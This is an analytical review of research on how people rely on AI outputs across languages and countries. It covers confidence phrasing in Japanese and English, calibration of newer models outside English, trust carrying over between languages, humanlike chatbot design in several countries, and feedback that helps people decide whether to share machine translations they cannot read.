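Hedges could contribute a lot to the total in Japanese. Suppose, for illustration, that 25% of the hedged Japanese answers were wrong and people relied on 30% of those. Hedges would then add 59% × 25% × 30% = 4.4% per marked answer, nearly as much as the highest possible figure for strengtheners. Rathi and colleagues argue that Japanese readers are willing to discount hedges, and that this cancels out the benefit of the model hedging more. They may well be right, but their formula leaves out hedges, so it can't establish this.

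#### Is more reliance worse?

The formula also leaves out the correct answers that people reject. With GPT-4o, people reading English would reject about 30 correct answers out of every 100 confident ones, and people reading Japanese about 18. If readers gained a point for each correct answer they relied on and lost a point for each wrong one, those reading English would score 51 points per 100 confident answers and those reading Japanese 55. The people reading Japanese would therefore do slightly better, despite the higher "risk".

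Relying on GPT-4o's confident Japanese answers makes sense as long as the harm from a wrong answer is less than about six times the benefit of a right one. That is probably true of trivia, but it may not be when someone asks whether two medicines are safe together.

With a weak model, the balance of gains and losses reverses. Confident answers from the smaller Llama model were wrong 38% of the time in English and 70% in Japanese. If people relied on them in the same way, they would gain 16 points per 100 confident answers in English and lose 31 in Japanese. There is therefore much more reason to worry about Japanese users of that model than of GPT-4o.

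### Whether the phrases and questions were equivalent

The Japanese hedges may have expressed less doubt than the English ones. GPT-4o's most common Japanese hedges included the phrase for "I think it's X". Raters classed the corresponding French and German phrases as moderate. The most common English hedges were phrases like "It could be X" and "It might be X", which sound more doubtful. If participants saw a similar selection, they might have relied more on "I think it's X" than on "It might be X" in any language.

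Rathi and colleagues could reply that a phrase should be judged by how much doubt it expresses to people who speak the language, not by its literal translation, and the Japanese raters did hear doubt in it. But a rating of 2 from Japanese raters may not mean the same as a 2 from English raters. Rathi and colleagues reduced this problem only somewhat by choosing raters who agreed with their own judgement of 15 sample phrases. The objection is weaker for strengtheners, because phrases equivalent to "It must be X" were common in both languages, and Japanese speakers relied on strengtheners more in Japanese too. An experiment that included literal translations alongside the phrases typical of each language could separate the two explanations.

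Participants also saw the same mix of markers in every language, whereas GPT-4o hedged most of the time in Japanese. Zhou and colleagues showed in *Rel-A.I.* that the mix affects reliance: people relied on moderate markers 57.4% of the time with a hesitant agent and 52.4% with a confident one. Someone who uses GPT-4o in Japanese every day might learn to discount its hedges even more than these participants did.

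Participants had to report at least an advanced level of fluency, but this was their own assessment. Anyone who overstated their English may have missed the difference between "I'm sure" and "I'm pretty sure", which would make the measured difference between the two languages larger than it is for fluent readers. The results also may not hold for Japanese people who speak little English.

Machine translation probably did little harm to short geography questions, but it is more of a concern for the exam questions. Someone had checked the Japanese translations by hand, but Rathi and colleagues used Google Translate for French, German and Mandarin. GPT-4o's overconfidence rate was slightly higher in those three languages than in Japanese, and some of its "errors" may have been faults in the translated questions.

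In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) checked 144 items from a professional translation of MMLU and found major defects in 38, mostly answer options that no longer matched the original.

Translation can also make a test too easy. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, gave 25 models the same questions in translations by humans and by a language model. The models did better on the machine translations in all 23 comparisons. On a reading test, they averaged 98.8% on the English original, 97.7% on the machine translations and 94.1% on the human ones. Using only the machine translations would have hidden most of the gap between English and the other languages on that test.

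### Newer models and other languages

Du and colleagues' study from November 2026 gives the best indication of whether confident errors are still more common outside English in models released after 2024. They tested 25 open "decision models" in 14 languages, including French, German and Chinese but not Japanese. These models give a probability for each possible answer instead of a sentence, so that other software can act on the number.

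For each model, Du and colleagues found the level of confidence above which 95% of its English answers were right, then applied the same cut-off to other languages. The share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 5% in English to between 6% and 7% in French, German and Chinese, and to 10% in Tamil. This share is close to a numerical version of the overconfidence rate. Confident errors were about 30% to 40% more common in French, German and Chinese than in English, compared with about 40% for GPT-4o in French and German. Newer models may therefore make far fewer confident errors overall but still make relatively more of them in other languages than in English. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, and no one read the confidence of the models Du and colleagues tested.

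The problem in Tamil depended heavily on the underlying model. Eight of the 25 models were built on Qwen3.8, a Chinese open model, and were between 13.6 and 17.8 percentage points less accurate in Tamil than in English. The other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7 points. Researchers who tested only Qwen-based models could easily have blamed Tamil for what was largely a weakness of Qwen3.8. Setting a separate cut-off for each language restored the 95% accuracy, but the models could then answer only 60% of the Tamil questions, compared with 85% in English.

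Models lower their confidence somewhat outside English. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, average accuracy fell by 3.5 points and average confidence by 1.8. *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026) also reports lower confidence when models judged how difficult texts were to read, averaging 0.77 for texts in other languages and 0.81 for English ones. But the models' confidence stayed high even on Greek textbooks, whose difficulty they judged poorly, so the lower average may not mean that they are underconfident outside English.

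The language in which a researcher asks about confidence can also change the result. Yeom and colleagues asked ten small models whether their own answers were correct, keeping the answers fixed and changing only the language of that request. The average mismatch between confidence and accuracy changed by up to 4 percentage points. Rathi and colleagues changed the language of the questions, examples and markers all at once, so they can't show which of these affected the models' confidence.

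*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) is more useful for understanding readers. It tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, on requests for study material that contained a false statement. When the models objected in Chinese, Hindi or Yoruba, most of their objections were indirect, such as calling a claim controversial. GPT-4o, by contrast, had used strengtheners in 80% of its marked Mandarin answers. A model can thus express high confidence in its own answers but correct users indirectly in the same language.

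In the same study, 300 English, German and Chinese speakers rated false statements before and after reading a model's response. English and German speakers rated the statement as inaccurate only about 29% of the time after an indirect objection, but 47% and 44% of the time, respectively, after an explicit one. Chinese speakers' ratings improved reliably only when the response first affirmed the statement and then objected indirectly. This surprising result may be due to chance, since the 300 people were split across three languages and four kinds of response, with about 25 in each group. The Chinese speakers were also more educated, and nobody took part in two languages, so this comparison is weaker evidence about language than the bilingual experiment.

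It is more realistic in another way, because participants read whole responses, which averaged about 47 lines. The objection took up only two or three of those lines, so some readers may have missed it. That could not happen when Rathi's participants saw a single phrase.

The human part of *Pushback in a Haystack* left out Hindi and Yoruba because the models did not consistently write natural-sounding text in them. Rathi and colleagues studied only languages with plenty of digital text and available crowdworkers. Confident errors are probably most common in languages such as Tamil and Swahili. Neither study measured how often people rely on confident answers in those languages, and using the Japanese or English rate would be little better than a guess.

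## Whether trust carries over between languages and countries

People who use a chatbot in two languages may judge it in one by how well it did in the other. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) reported in *Mind the Gap!* that bilingual writers who started with a Spanish writing assistant made less use of the English version afterwards. Results from one country may also not apply in another. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) found in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* that more humanlike chatbots seemed to raise trust in Brazil and lower it in Japan. Neither experiment measured whether people accept wrong advice, so both provide only limited evidence about overreliance.

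### Writing with the same assistant in English and Spanish

Choice independence is a principle from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. If someone prefers gamble X to gamble Y, they should still prefer it after a third gamble, Z, is mixed into both in the same proportion:

if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for any p between 0 and 1

Biswas and colleagues loosely apply a principle about preferences to languages. By that principle, how much a writer uses an assistant in English should depend on how well it works in English, regardless of how well it worked in Spanish.

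Thirty-two bilinguals in writing-related jobs, such as journalists, teachers and translators, each wrote two adverts for the wildlife charity WWF, one in English and one in Spanish. Sixteen wrote in English first and 16 in Spanish first, and each group had eight native speakers of each language. The most persuasive adverts earned bonuses of up to £10. The AI assistant ran on a small version of Llama 3.1, which scored 75% in English and 43% in Spanish on a test of following instructions. It did about equally well in both languages on a paraphrasing test.

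Writers could ask the assistant to draft new text, rewrite a passage in a chosen style or continue a sentence with a few more words. The main measure was how often they asked for a draft. Biswas and colleagues also calculated how similar each finished advert was to the text the assistant had produced, giving longer passages more weight.

For the English advert, the writers who started in English asked for 28 drafts, and those who had already written in Spanish asked for 10. The first group's English adverts were also 14.7% more similar to the assistant's text. For the Spanish advert, the writers who had started in English again asked for more drafts, but similarity differed by only 1%. Biswas and colleagues conclude that a weaker experience in Spanish discouraged people from using the assistant in English, and that a good experience in English may have encouraged them to use it in Spanish.

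The two results support each other less than they seem to, because both compare the same two groups of 16 people. The English-first group used the drafting feature more in both languages, which could also happen if more of its members liked such tools to begin with. Twenty-eight requests from 16 people is fewer than two each, so a few enthusiasts could account for much of the gap. Fewer people in the Spanish-first group tried the feature at all, so the gap wasn't due to a single heavy user, but with groups this small, chance is still a serious possibility. A short task beforehand, in the same language for everyone, would have shown whether the groups started out alike.

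Carrying over an impression may also be rational, although Biswas and colleagues suggest it isn't. The formal principle concerns gambles whose odds a person already knows. A writer new to the assistant doesn't know how good it is, and how well it writes Spanish is some evidence of how well it writes English, since the same model produces both. The writer makes a mistake only by giving that evidence too much weight, and the experiment can't show how much weight is right.

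There is better evidence that impressions carry over between tasks. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 US adults use one simulated AI system to check grammar (where it was right 30% of the time), plan trips (60%) and answer questions about pictures (90%). In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the system answer, then saw the correct answer. People who rated the system's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next expecting it to be about 3 points more accurate.

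Part of that link could come from people who give high ratings to everything. But the order of tasks was random, and when the analysis left out people's stated beliefs, the system's actual accuracy in one task also predicted their expectations in the next, which is harder to explain by a habit of giving high ratings. Participants also revised their beliefs only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the mathematical rule for learning from evidence, would require, so a poor first impression could last a while. Nobody changed language in this experiment, so the evidence on whether the same happens between Spanish and English still comes from the 32 writers.

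Biswas and colleagues consider two outcomes possible when the gap in quality is larger than the one between English and Spanish. The effect could be stronger, so that someone who first uses a chatbot in Tamil, where some models do much worse, might avoid it in English as well. Or the gap might be so obvious that people learn to judge the chatbot separately in each language.

### What readers gave, and who they thought wrote the adverts

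People lose out by using an assistant less only if it would have helped them. To test whether it would have, Biswas and colleagues gave 720 US residents £1.50 each, showed them a text about WWF and let them split the money between themselves and the charity. Native English speakers read English texts and native Spanish speakers read Spanish ones. Some texts came from the bilingual writers, and others came from people working without AI, the model alone or WWF.

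Donations did not differ between adverts by writers who had started in English and those by writers who had started in Spanish. The adverts by writers who used the assistant less therefore seem to have been no less effective, though the test was not sensitive because hardly any of the texts changed how much people gave. The one exception was the English adverts written without AI, where 25 of 80 readers gave nothing, compared with 13 of the 80 who read WWF's own statement.

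Readers couldn't tell whether a person or AI had written the adverts. About 57% thought AI had written texts that people wrote without it, compared with 54% for texts written with its help and 58% for texts it wrote alone. Readers who believed AI was the author were more likely to give nothing. Most of this difference came from Spanish-speaking women. Among them, those who thought AI wrote the advert gave an average of £0.73 and 23% gave nothing, compared with £0.94 and 6% among those who thought a person wrote it.

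Biswas and colleagues interpret this as people giving less because they think AI wrote a text. However, they asked about authorship after people had chosen their donation, so someone who disliked an advert and gave nothing might then have decided that a machine wrote it. The striking result also comes from one of four groups divided by sex and language, and they say they cannot explain why English and Spanish speakers differed. Telling a random half of readers that AI wrote the advert would better test whether the belief affects donations.

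Even if it does, people who gave less to a charity because they suspected an AI wrote its advert were reacting to the source, and nobody had to decide whether the advert was accurate.

### Humanlike chatbots in ten countries

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues first surveyed 1,100 people in ten countries. Participants chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food, in a language chosen for their country, then rated it on a scale from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike). The average rating was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

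Nigerians and Americans both took the survey in English but fell into different groups, so language can't easily explain the difference. Previous use of AI doesn't seem to explain it either, since Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no significant link between how much people had used AI and how humanlike they found the chatbot. People in some countries may still be more likely than others to choose the top of a rating scale, whatever the question.

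The randomised experiment covered only six of the countries: the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. In each country, 400 people talked to one of four versions of the chatbot. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied its design by giving some versions a human emoji, a name such as Alex, informal language and uneven response times. They separately varied its sociability by instructing some versions to be warm, show empathy and ask friendly follow-up questions. People who talked to the version with both changes rated it, on average, 0.39 points more humanlike than those who talked to the version with neither.

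Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured trust by asking participants how far they trusted the system and whether they thought its information was correct, and by having them play a trust game. Each participant received 100 points worth real money and could send any number of them to the AI. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the AI decided how many to return. Participants knew that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points. To measure engagement, the researchers counted messages, measured their length and asked participants whether they would use the system again.

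Across all six countries, people sent the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions. With 2,400 participants, this is good evidence that any average effect on the game was small. But people sent about a quarter of a standard deviation more messages to the most humanlike version.

Brazilians wrote longer messages to more humanlike versions, were more willing to use the system again, reported more trust in it and were more likely to say it would make a good friend. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues report that in Japan, self-reported trust, willingness to use the system again and seeing it as a friend all fell for the version with a human design and no added warmth. Self-reported trust thus seems to have moved in opposite directions in the two countries, but what people did with their points did not show a similar reversal.

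The country results are also quite likely to include some false positives. The experiment produced 108 estimates, from six countries, six outcomes and three comparisons with the plainest version, and about five of them would pass the usual test of significance by chance alone. With around 100 people per version in each country, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or larger. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call these analyses exploratory, but they partly base their recommendation for culturally informed governance on them. Researchers should try to replicate the Brazilian and Japanese results before anyone bases a chatbot's design or a rule on them.

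The chatbot itself may also have behaved differently between countries. In the survey, its instructions were always in English, even when it replied in Japanese. If that was also true in the experiment, an instruction to be informal and use emojis might have produced natural Portuguese but awkward Japanese. Specialists checked that the versions were realistic and consistent across languages, so this is less of a concern. Still, a Japanese participant who disliked the chatbot may have been reacting to GPT-4o's Japanese rather than to humanlike AI in general.

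In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) found that people in Japan cooperated with AI agents about as much as with humans in two games played for money, while Americans cooperated less with AI than with humans. The Japanese participants also felt similarly about exploiting a human and exploiting a machine. These results are compatible with the experiment on humanlike chatbots, because someone can be reluctant to cheat a machine and still dislike it when it acts chatty.

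Karpus and colleagues studied AI agents with interests of their own, such as someone else's self-driving car, and explicitly excluded cases where people use AI for their own purposes. Refusing to take advantage of such a car is very different from believing what a chatbot says about paracetamol.

### Why more trust need not mean more overreliance

Suppose a medical chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones to users in Lima, and the same to users in Oslo. Users in Lima accept 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, while users in Oslo accept 70% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. In a survey of how often people follow the chatbot, users in Lima would look more trusting because they accept 80 answers in all, compared with 68 in Oslo. But users in Oslo accept 12 wrong answers, compared with eight in Lima.

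Surveys and trust games can't show this because they don't separate right advice from wrong. *Mind the Gap!* has the same limitation. The writers in its study may have used fewer English drafts because they rejected good ones or because they recognized bad ones, and the number of requests would be the same in either case.

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) shows how much it can matter to measure trust in correct and incorrect advice separately. Community health workers in India judged both kinds of advice from chatbots with different personalities. In the clearer cases, they trusted 90% of the incorrect advice from a chatbot presented as a friend. Its score for "calibrated trust" was −15%. If that score is the share of correct advice trusted minus the share of incorrect advice trusted, the workers trusted only about 75% of its correct advice. The highest score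 for any chatbot was 81.4%. Asking the workers only how much they trusted each chatbot could have missed most of this.

Trust is still worth measuring. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports three small experiments, with 20 or 30 people each, in which participants regularly rated their trust in an AI system. Higher trust was correlated with more overreliance (0.50 to 0.78) and less underreliance (−0.74 to −0.90). These correlations come from decisions grouped by trust level, which probably makes the link look stronger than it is for any one person. But they give some reason to think that if a design raises Brazilians' trust, it will also lead them to accept more wrong answers.

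However, the correlations come from people doing the same task within one experiment, so they don't show that people in a country with an average trust rating of 8 overrely more than people in a country with an average of 6. People in the second country may rate more strictly, or be worse at spotting mistakes.

Even the ranking of countries by trust may depend on how researchers measure it. *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*, an experiment using described scenarios, found lower trust in Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom. An earlier survey had found high trust in India and Brazil. The experiment's estimates for those two countries were also higher, but they were not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that the two studies disagree, and it gives little support for a firm ranking.

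### Separating language from country and experience

In most comparisons between countries, several things differ at once. Karpus and colleagues define culture as country of residence, and their Japanese participants read translated instructions while the Americans read the English originals. A difference between the groups could therefore come from the language, beliefs about machines or how the researchers recruited people, and the data can't show which, a problem statisticians call confounding.

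Careful translation doesn't solve the problem. *Is It Culture or Is It Language?* (Ji, Zhang and Nisbett, 2004) gives the example of "pride", which has two common Chinese translations, one usually negative and the other positive. Both translate back into English as "pride", so back-translating a questionnaire would not catch the difference. The word "trust" could easily cause similar trouble in a ten-country survey.

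Ji and colleagues separated language from culture more successfully by testing bilinguals. They showed people three words, such as "monkey", "panda" and "bananas", and asked which two were most closely related. Pairing the monkey with the panda uses a category, and pairing it with bananas uses a relationship. Chinese bilinguals took the test in Chinese or English, chosen at random, and European Americans took it in English. Each person's score was the number of pairings by relationship minus the number by category.

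Students in Beijing averaged 3.24 in Chinese and 1.63 in English, so the language made a difference. But language couldn't explain everything, because Chinese students in the United States chose categories less often than Americans even when both groups took the test in English. Students from Hong Kong scored 1.31 in Chinese and 0.50 in English, a difference that could be due to chance. Ji and colleagues then tested 116 students in Beijing and Hong Kong in both languages, about two weeks apart, and again found an effect of language only in Beijing. They suspect that people in Hong Kong think similarly in both languages because they learn English early and use it alongside Chinese.

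Rathi and colleagues found that Japanese speakers relied on a model's hedges more in Japanese than in English. This may not hold for people who grew up speaking both languages, because they might read hedges the same way in each.

Testing the same people in both languages has another weakness, which the Spanish and English adverts illustrate. An impression people form in the first language can affect their results in the second. Rathi's participants had little chance to form an impression of the model's accuracy because they saw only the opening of each reply. In an experiment with full answers and visible mistakes, researchers would need to vary the order of the languages and check whether the result also holds when they compare only the language each person was tested in first.

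Participants' experience with language models before an experiment is harder to account for. Fleischmann and Graupner (2026) surveyed 502 students for *Lost In Translation?* and found that language proficiency and nationality both predicted how often students used language models. Researchers who compare fluent and less fluent English speakers may therefore be comparing frequent users with occasional ones.

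| Who takes part | What differs | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| People in different countries, each using their own language (Schimmelpfennig and colleagues; Karpus and colleagues) | Language, country, culture and experience | Whether the groups differ, without the reason |
| People in different countries, all using English | Country, culture and experience | Whether a difference remains when the language is the same |
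| The same bilinguals in two languages (Rathi and colleagues) | Language, and any habits that go with it | The effect of language on those people |
| Two random groups of bilinguals using the languages in opposite orders (Biswas and colleagues) | Which language people used first | Whether experience in one language carries over, if the groups are large enough |
| Bilinguals raised in two countries, each tested in both languages | Language and country, separately | The effect of each, and whether language matters more in one country |

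The last design separates language from country best, but it is also the hardest to carry out. Ji and colleagues found it almost impossible to recruit Americans who could read and write Chinese, even at a large university. The design also wouldn't fully separate country from experience with chatbots, so researchers would still have to match people on how much they had used them, or give everyone the same practice first.

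Two experiments could help separate the effect of language from the effects of country and experience. One would show identical English answers, some of them wrong, to people in Nigeria, India and the United States, and count how many wrong answers each group accepted. The other would show matched answers in Japanese and English to bilinguals in Japan. If the first found large differences between countries and the second found no large difference between languages, differences in trust would more likely come from country or experience than from language.

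## Deciding whether to send a translation one cannot read

Someone who asks a model to translate into a language they don't know can't read the result, unlike the bilingual people in Rathi and colleagues' experiment, who could read everything on the screen in both languages. Suppose Ana wants to pass official advice about COVID-19 to a neighbour who reads only Spanish. She understands the English but can't tell whether the Spanish means the same thing. If she sends it, her neighbour will act on a translation that nobody has compared with the original. A blind person who asks a chatbot to describe a photograph has a similar problem.

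Overreliance here means sending a bad translation, and underreliance means holding back a good one.

### Four kinds of feedback

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested whether feedback on a translation's quality helps people decide whether to share a translation they cannot read. They analysed the answers of 72 people in the United States who spoke English and little or no Spanish. Each participant saw 20 English sentences of COVID-19 guidance with Spanish translations, half of them bad. Participants decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual person to review it, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw one of four kinds of feedback and answered again.

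In an invented example, the English "Go to hospital if you have severe symptoms" becomes the Spanish "Vaya al hospital si tiene síntomas leves", which means "Go to hospital if you have mild symptoms".

| Feedback | How it works | What Ana might see |
|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | A program that detects translation errors marks words in the Spanish | "leves" in the colour for a critical error |
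| Explanation | Llama 3 comments on the translation in a few sentences | "The translation is fluent, but 'leves' means 'mild', not 'severe'." |
| Back-translation | Google Translate turns the Spanish back into English | "Go to the hospital if you have mild symptoms." |
| Question table | Llama 3 writes questions about the English, then answers them from both the English and the back-translation | "When should you go to hospital?", with the answers "with severe symptoms" and "with mild symptoms" in blue because they differ |

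Before seeing any feedback, people accepted 73% of the good translations and 49% of the bad ones. They did better than chance, perhaps because many knew a little Spanish. Ki and colleagues included people who could read some words and very simple sentences, and the average self-rating suggests about five in six participants could.

The next table gives results before and after feedback. The "before" figures for overreliance and underreliance are calculated from Ki and colleagues' counts of how decisions changed.

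| | Error highlights | Explanation | Back-translation | Question table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.3% → 64.7% | 63.4% → 69.3% | 60.3% → 71.6% | 65.9% → 76.5% |
| Bad translations accepted (overreliance) | 53% → 45% | 47% → 32% | 49% → 38% | 46% → 31% |
| Good translations held back (underreliance) | 27% → 25% | 27% → 29% | 31% → 20% | 22% → 15% |
| Confidence-weighted accuracy | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.23 → 0.35 | 0.19 → 0.39 | 0.28 → 0.49 |

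Accuracy improved significantly with every type of feedback except error highlights. Highlights probably helped so little because they mark Spanish words that the user can't read. One participant complained that the feedback "doesn't tell me what the highlighted translated words mean".

The people who got the question table had the highest final accuracy, but they were already more accurate before they saw it. Back-translation raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and the question table by 10.6. With only 18 people in each group, that difference gives little reason to prefer either one. The question table also relies on a back-translation for half its answers, so it will not reveal errors that don't show up in the back-translation.

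Ki and colleagues conclude that explanations increase overreliance, but they define the word differently, as changing a right decision to a wrong one after seeing feedback. This happened in 13.3% of decisions with explanations, 10.0% with highlights, 7.8% with the question table and 7.2% with back-translation. In 31 of the 48 such changes with explanations, people first accepted a good translation and then rejected it. They relied too much on the explanation and too little on the translation. Explanations reduced the acceptance of bad translations by about 15 percentage points, as much as the question table did and slightly more than back-translation, but people still held back good translations as often as before.

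Their measure of underreliance also differs, as it counts the wrong decisions that people kept after feedback. These made up 25.6% of all decisions with highlights, 21.1% with back-translation, 18.1% with explanations and 15.3% with the question table. Many were decisions to share a bad translation, which is overreliance in the sense used here.

Ki and colleagues recommend helping people compare the texts themselves rather than giving them a verdict. That may be right, but their experiment doesn't separate the form of the feedback from its accuracy. Llama 3 dates from 2024, and a better model might write explanations that mislead people less often, which could easily change the ranking.

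The last row of the table combines accuracy with confidence. Each right decision adds the person's confidence divided by five, each wrong one subtracts it, and the score is the average:

confidence-weighted accuracy = average of (+confidence ÷ 5 if right, −confidence ÷ 5 if wrong)

Ki and colleagues use this score to measure appropriate reliance. It penalises confident mistakes, but it also rises when people become more confident in all their decisions. Someone who is right 70% of the time scores 0.24 if their confidence is always 3, and 0.40 if it is always 5. The scores for bad translations alone are more informative. Before feedback, the score was 0.02, which means people were about as confident when they accepted bad translations as when they rejected them. It rose to 0.07 with highlights, 0.21 with back-translation, 0.32 with explanations and 0.34 with the question table.

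Some of the remaining mistakes may be matters of judgement. Five bilingual annotators decided which translations were safe to share. They all agreed on the good ones, but on average one of the five (20%) thought a "bad" one was safe. People who could not read the translations accepted 31% of the bad ones, which is not a terrible result by comparison.

### What back-translation reveals and hides

Suppose a program translates the medicine label "Take once a day" into Spanish as "Tome once al día". It has left "once" unchanged, but "once" means eleven in Spanish. If a second program translates this back into English as "Take eleven a day", the sender will spot the mistake. But the second program may also leave "once" unchanged and produce "Take once a day", which matches the original and hides the mistake. Back-translation can also raise false alarms, because the second program may garble a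 good translation.

*INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) measured how often errors in a translation disappear when it is translated back into English. Oksanen used operator manuals for farm machinery in 24 languages, with 5,332 planted errors. In one Finnish sentence, a service interval of 30 hours became 300. In another, "must" became "should" in the requirement that a tractor be heavier than the machine it pulls. A small open model translated the altered sentences into English, and a program checked whether each error was still visible.

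Excluding errors where a condition such as "after cleaning" was missing, 87% of the errors showed up in the model's English translation. Oksanen then trained the model further on other manuals from the same manufacturer, and the share fell to 67%. For errors that weakened "must" to "should" or "may", it fell from 94% to 30%. The model had apparently learned what such manuals usually contain and produced the familiar English sentence regardless of what the Finnish meant. Standard translation-quality scores rose at the same time, so a company relying on them would have chosen the model that was worse at revealing errors.

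Ana's chatbot probably wasn't specially trained on her leaflet. But medical warnings are formulaic too, and a model whose training data contains "Do not exceed the stated dose" thousands of times might restore it the same way.

In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) had models translate English passages through four other languages in turn and back into English, and had another model score how much of the meaning survived. They report that recent models, when told to translate faithfully, mostly reproduce awkward phrasing rather than tidying it up. If that holds generally, current models should hide fewer errors than Oksanen's small model did.

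However, Skorobogat and colleagues were mainly comparing models, whereas Ana has to decide about a single message. Oksanen cites earlier research in which round-trip translation scores matched human ratings well for whole systems but only weakly for single sentences. The method is also much less useful in languages with little digital text. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model Skorobogat and colleagues tested, passed 97% of the time on routes through languages such as Japanese, German and Turkish. On the two routes that included languages such as Hausa, Amharic, Quechua and Guarani, it passed 59% of the time, and the next-best model 32%. Going through four languages is a harsher test than going through one, but someone who sees a garbled back-translation from Amharic still can't tell which step went wrong and would probably have to reject the translation, even if the Amharic was fine.

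Back-translation also requires people to compare two English texts carefully, which they may not manage if the original is difficult. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, showed 306 English speakers an English text, a Chinese version and a prepared English paraphrase presented as a translation back from the Chinese. Some paraphrases were very easy to read but had lost much of the content, while others had content restored by a researcher.

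With simple stories, people rated the fuller versions higher, at 5.85 out of 7 compared with 5.27 for the others. With passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, the ratings were almost identical (5.23 and 5.21), although the fuller versions shared about three times as many of the original's content words. These passages were more difficult than the stories, but they were also older, more philosophical and much longer, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. Mao and colleagues asked for a general rating of quality, and people might have been stricter if someone's health had depended on the text. But many consent forms and insurance letters are hard to read in any language, so having the original on screen may not protect people much.

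### Doctors and discharge instructions

Doctors faced this decision before chatbots were common. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) gave 65 physicians who knew no Chinese 28 sentences from real emergency-department instructions, along with Google's Chinese translations. Bilingual physicians had judged 13 of the translations inadequate. The participants first decided without help whether they would give each translation to a patient, then decided again with either a back-translation or a label from a quality-estimation program, which scores a translation without comparing it to a correct version.

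The labels improved confidence-weighted accuracy from 11.2% to 19.6%, while back-translation left it almost unchanged (7.9% and 8.6%). But back-translation was far better at helping physicians catch dangerous errors. The translation of "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee" posed a high clinical risk, and 91% of physicians who saw the back-translation rejected it, compared with 37% of those who saw the label. For an instruction to start two antibiotics, the figures were 94% and 53%. The program had given its best label to two of the nine translations that posed at least a moderate risk.

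Back-translation didn't improve the overall score because the physicians who used it did worse than the others on the adequate translations. They seem to have become more suspicious of all the translations. A hospital might accept more rejections of adequate translations if an interpreter is available to handle them. Back-translation also failed badly on one sentence, a warning to avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin. Only 31% of physicians who saw its back-translation rejected the faulty Chinese, possibly because the back-translated English looked fine.

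Ki and colleagues' participants, by contrast, accepted more good translations after seeing back-translations. The difference may come from the test sentences. Ki and colleagues used human translations with planted errors, mostly meaning that had been changed, left out or added. The rest of the sentence would have been back-translated almost unchanged, so the error stood out. Google's Chinese translations were imperfect throughout, and their back-translations probably contained many oddities that didn't matter. Real users, like the physicians, are checking machine translations, although these have improved a lot since 2023.

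Most of the recent clinical research examines the translations rather than the people who decide whether to use them. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026), Spanish-speaking physicians and medical interpreters judged Claude Sonnet's translations of 100 sets of instructions to be accurate. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, medical translators reviewed translations by ChatGPT, Copilot and Google Translate into Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, translators scored AI and professional versions in four languages, including Somali, without knowing which was which.

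Studies like these can help a hospital decide which languages to allow, because translation quality in one language doesn't reliably predict quality in another. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* cites a finding by Rao and colleagues that ChatGPT beat Google Translate in Spanish but did worse in Vietnamese, and translated poorly into Russian. But the judges could all read both languages, so their ratings don't show whether a doctor who can't would catch the bad translations.

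### Sending a real message

Half of the translations in Ki and colleagues' experiment were bad, far more than people usually encounter. Mehandru and colleagues cite a 2019 study of discharge instructions in which 2% of Google's Spanish sentences and 8% of its Chinese ones risked clinically significant harm. If 20 of every 1,000 Spanish sentences were bad and people decided as they did in the experiment, those with the question table would send about six bad sentences and hold back about 150 good ones. Those without feedback would send about ten bad ones and hold back about 260 good ones. As in other studies that plant errors, the frequent errors may have made people warier than they would be in real use.

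People also send whole leaflets. If Ana checked a flawless 20-sentence leaflet one sentence at a time, with a 15% chance of wrongly rejecting each sentence, her chance of approving all 20 would be 0.85²⁰, or about 4%. This assumes her decisions are independent, and context might help her, but she would still very likely reject at least one sentence.

Asking for a bilingual review had no drawback in the experiment. Outside it, Ana may not know anyone who reads Spanish, and her neighbour might then get no advice. *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services* quotes an emergency paediatrician who said translated consent forms would have to be "instant for our pace of work". A doctor in that position may send a doubtful translation because waiting seems worse, and better feedback will not change that. *Legal, ethical, and policy challenges of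 artificial intelligence translation tools in healthcare* recommends that hospital guidelines address the earlier decision of whether to use AI translation or call a professional interpreter.

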